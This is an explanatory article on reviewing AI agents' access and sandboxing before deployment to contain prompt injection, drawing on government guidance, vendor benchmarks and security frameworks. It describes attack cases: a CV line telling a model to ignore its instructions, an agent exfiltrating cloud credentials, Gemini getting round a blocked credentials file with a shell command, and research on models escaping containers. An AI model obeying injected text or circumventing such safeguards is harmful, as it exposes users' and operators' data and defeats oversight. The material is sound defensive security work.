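# Isolation review of AI systems before deployment to limit damage from prompt injection

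## Prompt injection and the case for limiting its damage

Prompt injection, named in 2022, is an attack on software that uses a large language model. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of the software's operator or user. No known defence stops it every time, so in an isolation review, before a system goes live, the reviewers assume that an attacker has taken full control of the model. They list what the attacker could then read, change or send, and restrict the system until the organisation could tolerate the worst item left on the list.

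### Instructions and outside text in one sequence

Prompt injection is possible because a model takes in all its text as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each new token from all those before it. An application therefore has to put the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, and any material the task calls for, such as a web page or a file, into the same sequence. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give the operator's part more weight. But the marks are themselves tokens, and the training creates only a tendency, which a well-worded passage can overcome. In an essay that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan describe how attackers get around the usual defenses. Attackers can include the delimiters that developers use to separate untrusted text, or claim a higher rank when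 developers order instructions by priority.

In direct injection, the attacker submits the hostile text as the prompt. In *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, a 2023 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Martin R described an attack on MathGPT, an application that turned plain-language questions into code for doing mathematics. A security researcher worked out that the application would run submitted text as code, used this to get into the machine hosting the model, and extracted a secret API key, which a program uses to identify itself to another program.

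An attacker can carry out indirect injection without access to the application, by planting text in something the model will read while it works. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the NCSC in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate's CV contains a hidden line telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview.

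A recruiter may well catch a rigged CV, but the stakes are higher with agents. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with little human input at each step. A tool is any function the model can call, such as a database query, a web request or sending an email. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines agents partly by the fact that people check on them far less often than they act. It also points out that agents read web pages, emails and database records as part of their normal work, so they are routinely exposed to text written by strangers. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) notes that attacks can combine actions that are each within the agent's permissions, so the harm may not lie in any single step. For example, an email assistant has to be able to read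 the inbox and send mail, and those two permissions are enough for an injected line to make it forward a month of internal messages to an outsider.

An AI system hijacked by prompt injection is an example of what security engineers have long called a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The possible damage depends on the system's blast radius, which is everything an attacker could read, change or send after taking control of it. Isolation shrinks the blast radius by enforcing limits outside the model, so they hold whatever the model writes. For example, the system might use a database account that can read records but not alter them. Guardrails are filters, rules or approval steps that check inputs, outputs or proposed actions. Most of them make an attack less likely to succeed but don't reduce what a successful attack could reach.

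### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

David C wrote the NCSC post to argue against the belief, held by many web developers, that prompt injection is a new version of SQL injection, a flaw they have known about for nearly thirty years and know how to fix.

Programs use a language called SQL to query databases. A careless program builds its query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, such as a surname. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead, the database engine runs it, and the visitor may be able to read or alter the whole database through an ordinary field on a web page. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the engine a query containing a placeholder and sends the visitor's text separately as the value to use there. The engine treats that text only as a value, so no wording can turn it into a command.

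This works because a database engine treats commands and data differently. David C argues that a model does not, because "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can try to detect injected instructions, train the model to prefer the operator's, or label certain passages as data. All of these help, but each adds a distinction on top of a technology that has none itself. He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but in his view they can only make a model less likely to fail and less harmful when it does.

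Designers should assume that a successful injection can do whatever an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools could do, and should constrain those tools with ordinary software that does not depend on a model's judgement. A related rule of thumb is to reduce a model's privileges to match those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. Operators should log tool calls, since attackers usually need several tries and the failed ones leave traces. Buyers should distrust any product whose makers promise to "stop" prompt injection. If the risk that remains after these measures is too great for the system's security, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs". A tool that drafts replies for a clerk to read and send would probably be acceptable, but one that pays incoming invoices with no other check on the amount or the payee probably would not.

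David C's worry is based partly on the history of SQL injection. By the time these attacks peaked, around 2010, developers had built SQL into many websites without protecting them, and a decade of breaches followed. He fears that companies are now embedding language models just as fast.

The NCSC argues that prompt injection "may never" have a complete cure. How much this matters in practice depends on how often attacks succeed, since an imperfect defense can still be acceptable if it rarely fails. Developers now publish some attack success rates.

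### Likelihood and damage

Anthropic's May 2026 engineering post, *How we contain Claude across products*, divides the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply the probability of a successful injection by the damage it would do, which gives the expected damage. Anthropic's engineers report that training and safeguards have lowered the probability, while the potential damage has grown with the models' abilities and the access people give them. A year earlier, the company would have refused outright to give its Claude models enough access to take down an internal service, but by May this was routine. If the probability falls tenfold while wider access makes each successful injection twenty times as damaging, the expected damage doubles.

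Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 4.7 on a prompt injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The attack success rate, the share of attempted injections that achieve the attacker's goal, was roughly 0.1% on single attempts. It was around 5 to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker revises the text based on earlier results.

A short calculation connects figures of this sort. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one success is

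1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 0.1%, this comes to 9.5% for 100 attempts and 63% for 1,000, so a rate that looks negligible for one attempt matters when an attacker can keep trying for free.

The measured figure for Opus 4.7 is nonetheless well below 9.5%, and the gap is wider for older models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.5 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. VentureBeat reports a test of Opus 4.6 on tasks where the model operates a computer through its graphical interface.

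| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Repeated attempts, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10; 63% at 100 | 38% at 10; 99% at 100 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 | over 99.9% at 200 |
| Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | about 0.1% | 5–6% at 100 | 9.5% at 100 |

The tests differ, so the rows do not show a trend from model to model. They do show that attempts are not independent. The likeliest reason is that successes cluster. Suppose a test has 100 scenarios. In 99 of them the attack never works, and in the last it works one time in ten. The average over all attempts is 0.1%, exactly as before. But after 100 attempts at each scenario the attacker has almost certainly broken the weak one and none of the others, so the measured rate is 1%, and it is still 1% after 1,000. In general, when scenarios differ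 in difficulty, putting their average rate into the formula overstates the result, because the curve 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* rises steeply for small *p* and then flattens. (Mathematicians will recognise Jensen's inequality for a concave function.)

A company deploys one particular system, so a benchmark average may not apply to it. If its system resembles the weak scenario, the relevant *p* is one in ten. Clustering also matters when an attacker sends the same email to 1,000 inboxes. At a 0.1% success rate, the expected number of victims is one. But the text and the model are the same each time, so the outcomes will tend to be correlated, and a long run of campaigns with no victims may end in one with hundreds.

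An attacker who learns from each failure should do better on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, so the formula can also understate the danger. Clustering seems to have outweighed learning for Opus 4.7, but it may not for another model or a more skilful attacker.

### Could better training make the problem negligible?

Some people who build these models hope that the likelihood of a successful attack will keep falling until it hardly matters. If attacks almost never work, limiting an agent's access sacrifices more usefulness than the added protection is worth. When Opus 5 appeared in July 2026, Boris Cherny of Anthropic called it "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported that no attack had succeeded across 129 browser scenarios, and contrasted this with OpenAI's admission the previous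 December that the problem may never be fully solved. Less than a year before the release, Schneier had said there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

AI models have become more resistant to prompt injection. Syed and colleagues cite an early benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which about one attack in four succeeded against an agent using GPT-4. In September 2026 Anthropic published a system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, for Claude Fable 5.1. It gives results on Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect injection, which grew out of the public attack competitions that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. The rates for Opus 5 were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026)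 for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. By November, Mowshowitz (2026) was reviewing the next generation of models in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

An operator who uses another company's model cannot rely on these numbers. Among the rival models in the Fable 5.1 comparison, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most robust, and attacks on it succeeded within fifteen attempts 9.2% of the time. For most of the rival models, the rate was between 24% and 53%.

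Even for a single model, the rate depends heavily on the attacks used. In July, The Decoder gave Opus 5's rate on the Gray Swan benchmark as 2.0% after fifteen attempts. By September it was 4.8%. Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to what it reports. It had also begun testing with its classifiers on, which meant that some requests were handed to an older model. But it found that this made no difference to robustness on the benchmark, so the new attacks are the likelier cause of the increase.

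A stronger attacker produced a much larger jump. Gray Swan also makes Shade, an automated system that learns to write injections by trial and error. Anthropic tested it on 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each, and then repeated the test with a version that Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Against Opus 5 with reasoning switched on, the success rate per attempt rose from 2.68% to 90.93%, though the model and scenarios were the same. The value of *p* therefore depends on the attacker as well as the model, and a low *p* against past attacks is weak evidence of how the model will fare against future ones.

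Fable 5.1 did better against the stronger Shade, but 56.87% of attempts still succeeded, and the attacker succeeded at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic then added probes, a guardrail that inspects what tools return before the model acts on it. The success rate per attempt fell to 12.80%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 38 to 36. The probes therefore greatly reduce the risk from a single attempt but do very little to stop an attacker who can make 200.

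Anthropic points out that every successful attack in the stronger Fable 5.1 test came through the older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to which a cybersecurity classifier had diverted about 64% of the requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a break. That is encouraging, but the requests the classifier let through may have carried the milder attacks, and a customer is exposed to the weaknesses of whichever model answers. Anthropic also calls the test deliberately permissive, because the attacker trained on the same scenarios used in the test, while real attackers seldom know their target so well and risk detection each time they try. This is a fair reason not to read 56.87% as a forecast, but it is less reassuring for widely sold products, since an attacker can buy the same product and practise in private. The first version of Shade trained against earlier Claude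 models, and its attacks still worked on later ones.

No single kind of task is safe across models, either. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment but did badly with a graphical interface. Under Shade, Fable 5.1 showed the reverse pattern, with only two successes in 2,800 attempts on graphical tasks. Risk also depends on how the attack reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates when attacks came directly through chat and higher ones when they came through tools and external content.

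The figures support the hope that the best models will resist a casual attacker who sends a known trick once, but not that they will resist a patient one. Researchers who tailored their attacks to published defences have repeatedly broken those defences, and operators of systems that handle valuable data should expect patient attackers.

Better resistance to strangers' text would not stop an attack that arrives through the user. In February 2026, during an exercise inside Anthropic, a researcher sent an employee a friendly request to run a ready-made prompt in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Among routine setup steps, the prompt asked Claude to read the file holding the employee's cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey, a filter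 had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic's engineers remark that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. Training a model to refuse more harmful requests might help, but this skill need not improve along with resistance to injected text. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test, yet it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic compared. The engineers concluded that a network rule blocking the outgoing request regardless of its purpose, and a file boundary keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach, would have stopped the theft.

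## What an isolation review examines, and when

Limits like these are easiest to set before a system goes live, when nobody yet depends on the access they remove. After launch, staff build routines around what the agent can do and other software starts using its output, so a new restriction is likely to break something people rely on.

### Why the review comes before launch

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* uses a fictional company to illustrate the danger. The Australian Signals Directorate published this guidance in May 2026 with cyber security agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand.

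A company lets a procurement agent approve purchases and write to vendors. The company gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files to avoid friction, and checks those permissions only once, at launch. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs and trust its actions. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow that was rated low-risk, and sends carefully worded requests through it to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs show a trusted agent doing its ordinary job, which delays discovery.

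The attacker gains the agent's permissions and the trust that other agents place in it. A reviewer could have read the permissions off a list on the first day. The trust is harder to find because it is set in other systems and grew after the only check. Rating the compromised tool by itself would not have helped either. Although the tool did little itself, it could send requests to an agent that could approve payments, so a reviewer has to trace what each component can reach through others.

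A decision that was sound at launch can become unsafe later. In another of the guidance's hypothetical cases, a customer support agent checks its permissions at start-up and then relies on the stored result. When an attacker takes over a scheduling component, the agent keeps calling account-management functions that should require fresh approval for each request. Poor separation then lets the attacker move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the general point that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining what it is authorised to do there.

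These cases show how a compromise could spread, though being invented they are no guide to how often it happens.

### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

The agencies tell organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would rule out the procurement agent. But the guidance also sets out approval rules for high-stakes actions, so the agencies evidently expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks.

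They recommend threat modelling (working out who might attack a system, how, and why) before deployment. They suggest starting from two public catalogues of attacks on AI systems, MITRE ATLAS and one from the OWASP GenAI Security Project. They acknowledge that existing catalogues concentrate on weaknesses of language models and may leave out attacks specific to agents. These gaps matter less for an isolation review, because it starts from what an attacker could reach, whatever technique they used.

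The guidance advises organisations to divide systems into segments to limit how far damage can spread, put high-risk agents in separate domains, and run agents where they cannot write to logs. In its example, a malicious insider asks a software update agent to install a security patch on every device and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because it has write access across the file system. If the company had withheld write access to the logs, the evidence would have remained intact.

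The agencies also recommend phased deployment. An organisation starts the agent on restricted interfaces or in a sandbox, widens its access and independence in steps, and withdraws them if evaluations go badly. This makes withdrawal part of the plan before anyone depends on the agent. But a first phase without incidents mostly shows how the agent behaves when nobody is attacking it, and the agencies warn that models may act differently under evaluation. A good record with narrow access is therefore weak evidence that the agent will be safe with wider access, so each step deserves its own review of what the agent could newly reach.

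### Standards and legal duties

The guidance is advisory, and its disclaimer says it should not be treated as legal advice. ETSI, a European standards body, uses firmer language in TS 104 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, published in April 2025. The specification contains 13 principles, divided into 72 items that an organisation can track. In it, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

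Several of the requirements overlap with an isolation review. Developers and operators must keep an inventory of their assets and how these connect, give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and assess the risk of those permissions. Operators must test the system before deploying it. If developers find a threat they cannot resolve, they must tell the operators, who must tell the users. This last duty is relevant to prompt injection because no developer can promise to have removed it.

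The specification does not define how much separation is enough, so the outcome depends on how critically someone reads the list of permissions. A company could list every permission of the procurement agent as necessary, attach a risk assessment to each, and still have an agent that can pay a fraudster.

ETSI adopted the same provisions as a full European Standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025. IoT Insider reports that national standards bodies approved it by vote. They had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw anything that conflicted with it. ETSI's schedule calls this "national transposition", which here means only that the text enters national catalogues of standards, although the same term is used for turning EU directives into national law. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None"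 under related directives or regulations. A company has to follow the standard only if a law, a regulator or a contract requires it to.

The law may impose separate duties. ETSI notes that developers may be "providers" and operators "deployers" under the EU's AI Act, and that either may have obligations under data protection law. Whether a duty is already in force depends on the dates set in the law and the kind of system, not on whether the system complies with a voluntary standard.

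### The PEACH procedure

A more detailed method comes from cloud computing. Researchers at the security company Wiz and elsewhere had found several flaws that could have let one customer of a cloud service read another's data. Wiz's *Introducing PEACH, a tenant isolation framework for cloud applications* traces these flaws to badly implemented security boundaries, usually made worse by otherwise harmless bugs in customer-facing interfaces. Vendors had no common vocabulary for describing such boundaries and no agreed minimum, so Wiz proposed one. PEACH stands for the five qualities by which reviewers judge the boundaries between tenants, which are the customers or user groups that share a service.

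The review begins by mapping the interfaces through which customers can send input to the system. For each one, Wiz's *Modeling Tenant Isolation* calls for checking whether all tenants share it or each has a separate copy. An agent needs a wider map because it also takes in emails, web pages and files from people who are not customers. Reviewers should therefore count every source of text, and every tool that returns text, as an interface.

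Reviewers then rate each interface's complexity, by which Wiz means how much control an attacker would have over how the system processes their input. A dropdown menu is very simple because the attacker can only pick from values the developer foresaw, while a box that runs submitted code is highly complex. Wiz uses complexity to predict vulnerability, reasoning that more control gives an attacker more chances to find something the developer overlooked.

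The third step is to identify what separates one tenant's copy from another's. Wiz lists six types of boundary:

- **Hardware separation:** tenants run on different physical machines.
- **Hardware virtualization:** tenants share a machine but run in separate virtual machines, which are simulated computers.
- **Containerization:** tenants run in separate containers, which divide up a single operating system.
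- **Network segmentation:** tenants' machines are on one network, divided into private sections.
- **Data segmentation:** tenants share storage, but each has unique keys that encrypt its data or control access to it.
- **Identity segmentation:** each tenant has a role whose policy refuses everything except what it expressly permits.

A system may combine several of these. Reviewers can tell little from a boundary's type about how well it was built, so they check each boundary against five hardening factors. Wiz illustrates them with ChaosDB, a flaw it disclosed in August 2021 in Cosmos DB, Microsoft's cloud database. Customers could run code in a built-in notebook. Wiz's researchers started one, exploited a bug to gain higher privileges inside it, and changed the firewall rules to get unrestricted network access. They then logged in to the service's internal systems, where they could retrieve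 and decrypt other customers' credentials.

| Hardening factor | What reviewers check | Gap Wiz found in Cosmos DB |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Tenants have minimal permissions and no access to each other's data; the service checks privileges before each operation | A customer's virtual machine had access to a shared administrator certificate |
| Encryption | Each tenant's data and logs have their own key | A shared key encrypted the tenants' API keys |
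| Authentication | Each tenant has its own key or certificate for contacting the systems that manage the service, which reject self-signed ones | The service did not validate a self-signed certificate |
| Connectivity | Machines cannot reach each other or outside resources without approval | Network controls applied only inside the customer's container, which could also reach the management system |
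| Hygiene | No stray secrets, software or logs that would help an attacker go further | Tenants could reach unrelated certificates and keys |

PEACH has no points system, and averaging results across its factors would mislead, because a boundary is only as strong as its weakest part. If one administrator certificate opens every tenant's data, good results on the other four factors do not make up for it.

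Finally, reviewers record their findings in a diagram of the interfaces and boundaries and a table of how the vendor implemented each one. They need both because a diagram can make weak isolation look strong. In Cosmos DB, as far as Wiz could tell, each notebook ran in a container inside a virtual machine. A diagram would show those two layers but not implementation flaws such as firewall rules that an attacker inside the container could rewrite.

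The Cosmos DB case is good evidence that the PEACH checklist can describe a real failure, but weaker evidence that reviewers using it beforehand would have noticed all five gaps, because Wiz analysed the system from outside and already knew how the attack had gone. Wiz also uses PEACH to review its own product designs.

### Three remedies, and when to stop

Wiz's *Improving Tenant Isolation* offers three ways to act on the findings. The first is to simplify an interface so that it accepts only the kind of input the task needs. For example, customers choosing among four delivery dates don't need a text box. For an AI service, this might mean replacing free-form prompts with a limited set of requests, which would make the service somewhat less useful.

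Vendors can also separate tenants better by hardening an existing boundary, replacing it with a stronger type or adding another. Wiz considers a well-hardened virtual machine suitable for any interface, however complex. A container is usually adequate for a simple interface but not, on its own, for a complex one. A virtual machine without enough hardening may not be adequate either, as the Cosmos DB notebooks showed.

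Duplication, the last remedy, gives tenants separate copies of a component they used to share. Suppose 500 customers use one file scanner, and an attacker who compromises it can read everything it handles. Five regional copies serving 100 customers each would cut the exposure to 100 customers. A copy per customer would cut it to one, but the vendor would have 500 scanners to run and update.

Wiz warns against over-isolation because of that expense. It advises vendors to weigh isolation against budget, compliance requirements and the sensitivity of the data, to duplicate complex components before simple ones, and to separate no more than necessary. Over-isolation can also weaken security, because vendors must patch and configure every extra copy, and a neglected copy may be easier to break into than a well-maintained shared one.

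### When the interface is a model

The year after it released PEACH, Wiz applied the framework to generative AI. Wiz's *How to leverage generative AI in cloud apps* uses the example of an online shop whose assistant needs access to purchase histories so that it can answer questions such as which camera fits the memory card a customer bought last year. Customers will expect that nobody else can see their questions or purchases, and that no other customer can tamper with the answers.

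Reviewers can tell almost nothing about a chat box's complexity from its appearance, because it looks like any other text field. MathGPT had a box for maths questions, and the application ran code that a model wrote in response to what people typed. Wiz says that a prompt is, at worst, like a database query or a program typed into a notebook, so it tells reviewers to assume that prompt input is a high-complexity interface until they know how the service handles it.

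Reviewers need to find out what the model connects to. Answering a prompt does not alter the model, so a prompt to an unconnected model does not affect the next customer. The danger comes from the databases, plug-ins and code-running environments that the model can use. Wiz rates the interface's complexity as medium if the model has no access to its surroundings or can only read them, and as high if the model can write freely to other components.

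Assuming the worst is sensible because underrating a system's risk can do much more harm than overrating it. Underrating a system that can run code may expose every customer, and the vendor may learn of the exposure from the attacker. If a harmless chat box is overrated, the vendor wastes some money on isolation until somebody looks up what the chat box is connected to.

A medium rating does not make read access harmless. If the shop's assistant can read every customer's history, a well-worded prompt might extract someone else's, even though the model cannot change a single record. A safer design has the shop's ordinary software look up the logged-in customer and pass only that person's purchases to the model. (Wiz treats which data stores customers may share as a separate question.)

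The complexity rating is less informative for agents than for an AI shop assistant. Most useful agents can send, edit or delete something, so nearly all of them will be rated high-complexity. Reviewers learn more by asking which tools the agent has and what boundaries surround them.

### Two quick screens

A full review takes time, but developers often want to know within minutes whether a design is dangerous. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives them a quick test. An agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these prevents the theft.

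Willison's example is GitHub's official connector for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. GitHub hosts software projects, and anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public one. The connector let an agent read those issues, read the user's private projects, and create pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. An attacker could file an issue whose text told the agent to copy private material into a pull request that the attacker could read. A review that checks for the trifecta would flag this connector, because it supplied all three capabilities by itself.

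The trifecta covers only data theft, however. An agent that reads customers' support tickets and can delete database records passes the test if it cannot send anything out, but a single malicious ticket could still make it delete the records.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case by broadening the third part. Within a session, an agent that works unsupervised should have no more than two of these properties:

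- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" includes deleting records, so the rule flags the support agent. Its format comes from an older rule for programmers working on Google's Chromium browser, who may combine at most two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Willison dates the older rule to 2019.

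Meta's example is Email-Bot, an assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. It has all three properties, so a spam email could make it forward private messages to a stranger. To remove one of the properties, Meta suggests that the bot read mail only from trusted senders, work without any sensitive data, or send new emails only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Limiting the senders is probably the weakest option, since an attacker can break into a trusted sender's account.

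An agent may also switch properties partway through a session. For example, it could research a topic on the open web and then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it accesses internal systems. It may have read a hostile page, but it can't send out what it finds in those systems.

The dispute over Meta's rule concerns agents that have A and C without B. Meta's diagram originally labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison objected in his series of posts, *Prompt injection*, that an agent which reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg of Meta replied that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can only change things that do not matter to its user's security. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". The reply answers the objection, but someone must then decide which systems count as sensitive,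 and that takes something close to a review. The reply also leaves out harm to other people. A hijacked research agent with no access to its user's secrets could still post spam across the web, a risk that Meta says the rule does not address.

Neither screen deals well with hostile requests from inside an organisation. The insider who had the update agent clean up the firewall logs needed no outside text and stole no data. If developers count employees' requests as trustworthy, that agent has only B and C, so it passes. On the same assumption, Claude Code would pass in the exercise where an employee pasted in a stranger's prompt and lost their cloud credentials.

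Some at Anthropic think the trifecta may already be out of date. In August 2026 the company reported a test of coding agents by an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models running in "auto mode", in which software rather than a person approves the agent's actions. Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar said the announcement should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta".

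The result is impressive, but the 720 attempts came from only 72 scenarios, and because successes tend to cluster, the number of scenarios matters more. With none of the 72 broken, up to about 4% of similar scenarios could still be breakable. If all the attempts were independent, zero successes would put the true success rate per attempt below about 0.4% with 95% confidence.

Willison asked for more independent confirmation and described an attack he doubted auto mode could stop. In this attack, a software package's setup instructions include a step to download model files before running the tests, and the program that downloads them is malicious. The request looks ordinary because agents routinely follow such instructions. He concluded that he would put more effort into running agents without access to anything harmful.

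Both screens are best for sorting designs early, because they count capabilities without measuring how well each limit is enforced. A developer could truthfully report that an agent has no permission to contact the outside world when the only barrier is a firewall rule that the agent can edit, as in the Cosmos DB notebooks.

### Keeping a review current

A review covers the system as it is on one day, but developers may add tools to an agent every week. Wiz calls the resulting gap isolation drift. It arises when developers unintentionally depart from the design or add new functions later. Wiz advises vendors to start reviewing in the design phase, repeat the review before every major release, and run automatic tests that check whether the boundaries work as designed.

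ETSI requires developers and operators to revisit their threat modelling whenever they add or update a setting or configuration option. It also recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and repeat the security testing.

Waiting for a major release to review an agent is probably too slow. A user can connect a new tool in a minute without any release, and Willison complains that MCP encourages people to mix tools from different sources. A better trigger is any change in what the agent can reach or who can reach it, such as a new tool, credential or source of text. Reviewers who kept the PEACH table can re-examine only the rows that changed.

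Drift can also begin outside the agent, as it did when other agents came to trust the procurement agent. The Five Eyes agencies recommend keeping a registry of approved agents and their roles, and regularly comparing it with the agents running. A registry that also listed which systems act on each agent's output would have revealed the growing trust.

Replacing the model invalidates less of an isolation review than adding a tool does. Reviewers already assume that the attacker controls the model, so their list of reachable data and actions should stay the same. Attack success rates, however, need to be measured again for each new model.

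A more capable model may, however, find a route that the reviewers overlooked. Willison describes an attack on Antigravity, Google's programming environment, that the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated in November 2025. By default, Antigravity refused to open files on a project's ignore list, including one that held cloud credentials. Following instructions hidden in a web page, Google's Gemini model tried to open the credentials file with two file-reading tools and failed. It then worked out that it could print the file with a shell command. An automatic test that tried to read the file with every tool the agent had would have found this route.

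## Boundaries around code the agent runs

As the Antigravity attack showed, a rule inside any one tool protects very little once an agent can run commands. A hijacked agent can write a program to do what the tool blocks, and the computer will run it with all the permissions of the user's account. On a developer's laptop, that program could usually read private keys and every project on the disk, delete files, install software that remains after the session ends, and connect to other machines on the office network.

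Banning particular commands doesn't help much. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, point out that hostile code can rename a forbidden program or write its own version. The operating system or the hardware has to enforce the limit for it to be effective.

### What each boundary shares with the host

A sandbox runs on a computer called its host. The host's kernel, the core of its operating system, controls files, memory and the network, and programs use system calls to request access to them. A bug in the code that handles a system call can let a program take over the host. The four common boundaries differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel hostile code can reach.

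A process sandbox runs the agent's commands as ordinary programs on the host, but the kernel blocks some of their actions, such as writing outside the project folder. Seatbelt does this on macOS, and bubblewrap and Landlock do it on Linux. Hostile code can still reach every file and network address the rules permit. It also still makes system calls to the host's kernel, so it is "only one system call away from host compromise", in the words of the gVisor project's introduction for security researchers. Developers can block the calls a program doesn't need, but a coding agent may have to build and test almost anything, so its rules have to be loose.

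A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network. It is packaged as an image, which bundles all the software the program needs. Hostile code inside normally sees only the image and any host folders the operator has attached, or "mounted", so the operator is less likely to expose a secret by accident. But all the containers on a machine share the host's kernel, so a kernel bug affects every one of them, according to *Tracekit Box* (2026). Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), working with the UK AI Security Institute, found in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* that leading models often escape from misconfigured containers.

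gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary program that reimplements Linux's system calls. If code in the container asks for its process number, the Sentry answers from its own table and the host's kernel never receives the request. When the Sentry does need the host, it makes its own call from a short permitted list. An attacker who wants to get out therefore has to defeat the Sentry and then the host's kernel, which share no code. The drawback is that any Linux feature the developers have not reimplemented is missing, so some programs will not run.

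A virtual machine has a complete kernel of its own, so hostile code that takes over that kernel is still confined to the virtual machine. To escape, the code has to exploit a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, or in the simulated devices that connect the machine to the host, such as its network card. The host has to set memory aside for each virtual machine and boot a second operating system. A microVM reduces this overhead by using a stripped-down kernel and very few simulated devices. Firecracker, which Amazon uses for its cloud services, is the best-known software for running microVMs.

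Wang and Zheng give approximate start-up times for all four:

| Boundary | What it shares with the host | What hostile code can still reach | Start-up time | Inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The kernel, and files within the rules | Permitted files and addresses; the host's kernel | 6 ms (Sandlock); 30 ms (bubblewrap) | Someone must write rules that fit the work |
| Container | The kernel | Mounted folders; the host's kernel | 300 ms (Docker) | Images to build and update |
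| Container with gVisor | The kernel, but only through the Sentry | Mounted folders; the Sentry | 200 ms | Some programs do not run |
| Virtual machine | The hardware and hypervisor | Mounted folders; the hypervisor and simulated devices | 100 ms (Firecracker); longer for a full machine | Reserved memory; a second system to maintain |

Wang and Zheng, who make Sandlock, timed only Sandlock and Docker, so the other figures are rough guides. In these figures, a Firecracker virtual machine starts faster than a container because Firecracker has so little to load.

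Start-up time matters most if every command gets a new sandbox. An agent that runs 30 commands a minute would wait nine seconds of each minute for containers that take 300 milliseconds to start, but less than a fifth of a second for Sandlock. If one container lasts the whole session, the user waits 300 milliseconds once. Delays after start-up can also be small. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a deployment in healthcare, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, while a reply from the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds.

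None of these boundaries protects what the operator puts inside. If a company mounts its customer database in a virtual machine, hostile code running there can read it without escaping. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) therefore separates the boundary that protects the host from the one between the sandbox and outside networks, which has to stop mounted data from leaving.

### How strong a boundary needs to be

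Under Wiz's standard, a container alone is enough only for simple interfaces, so an agent that runs code needs something stronger, such as a well-hardened virtual machine. An attacker who can run code can try one system call after another until one exposes a weakness. Wang and Zheng agree for the hardest case, in which hostile customers share a machine, and recommend a microVM over their own product.

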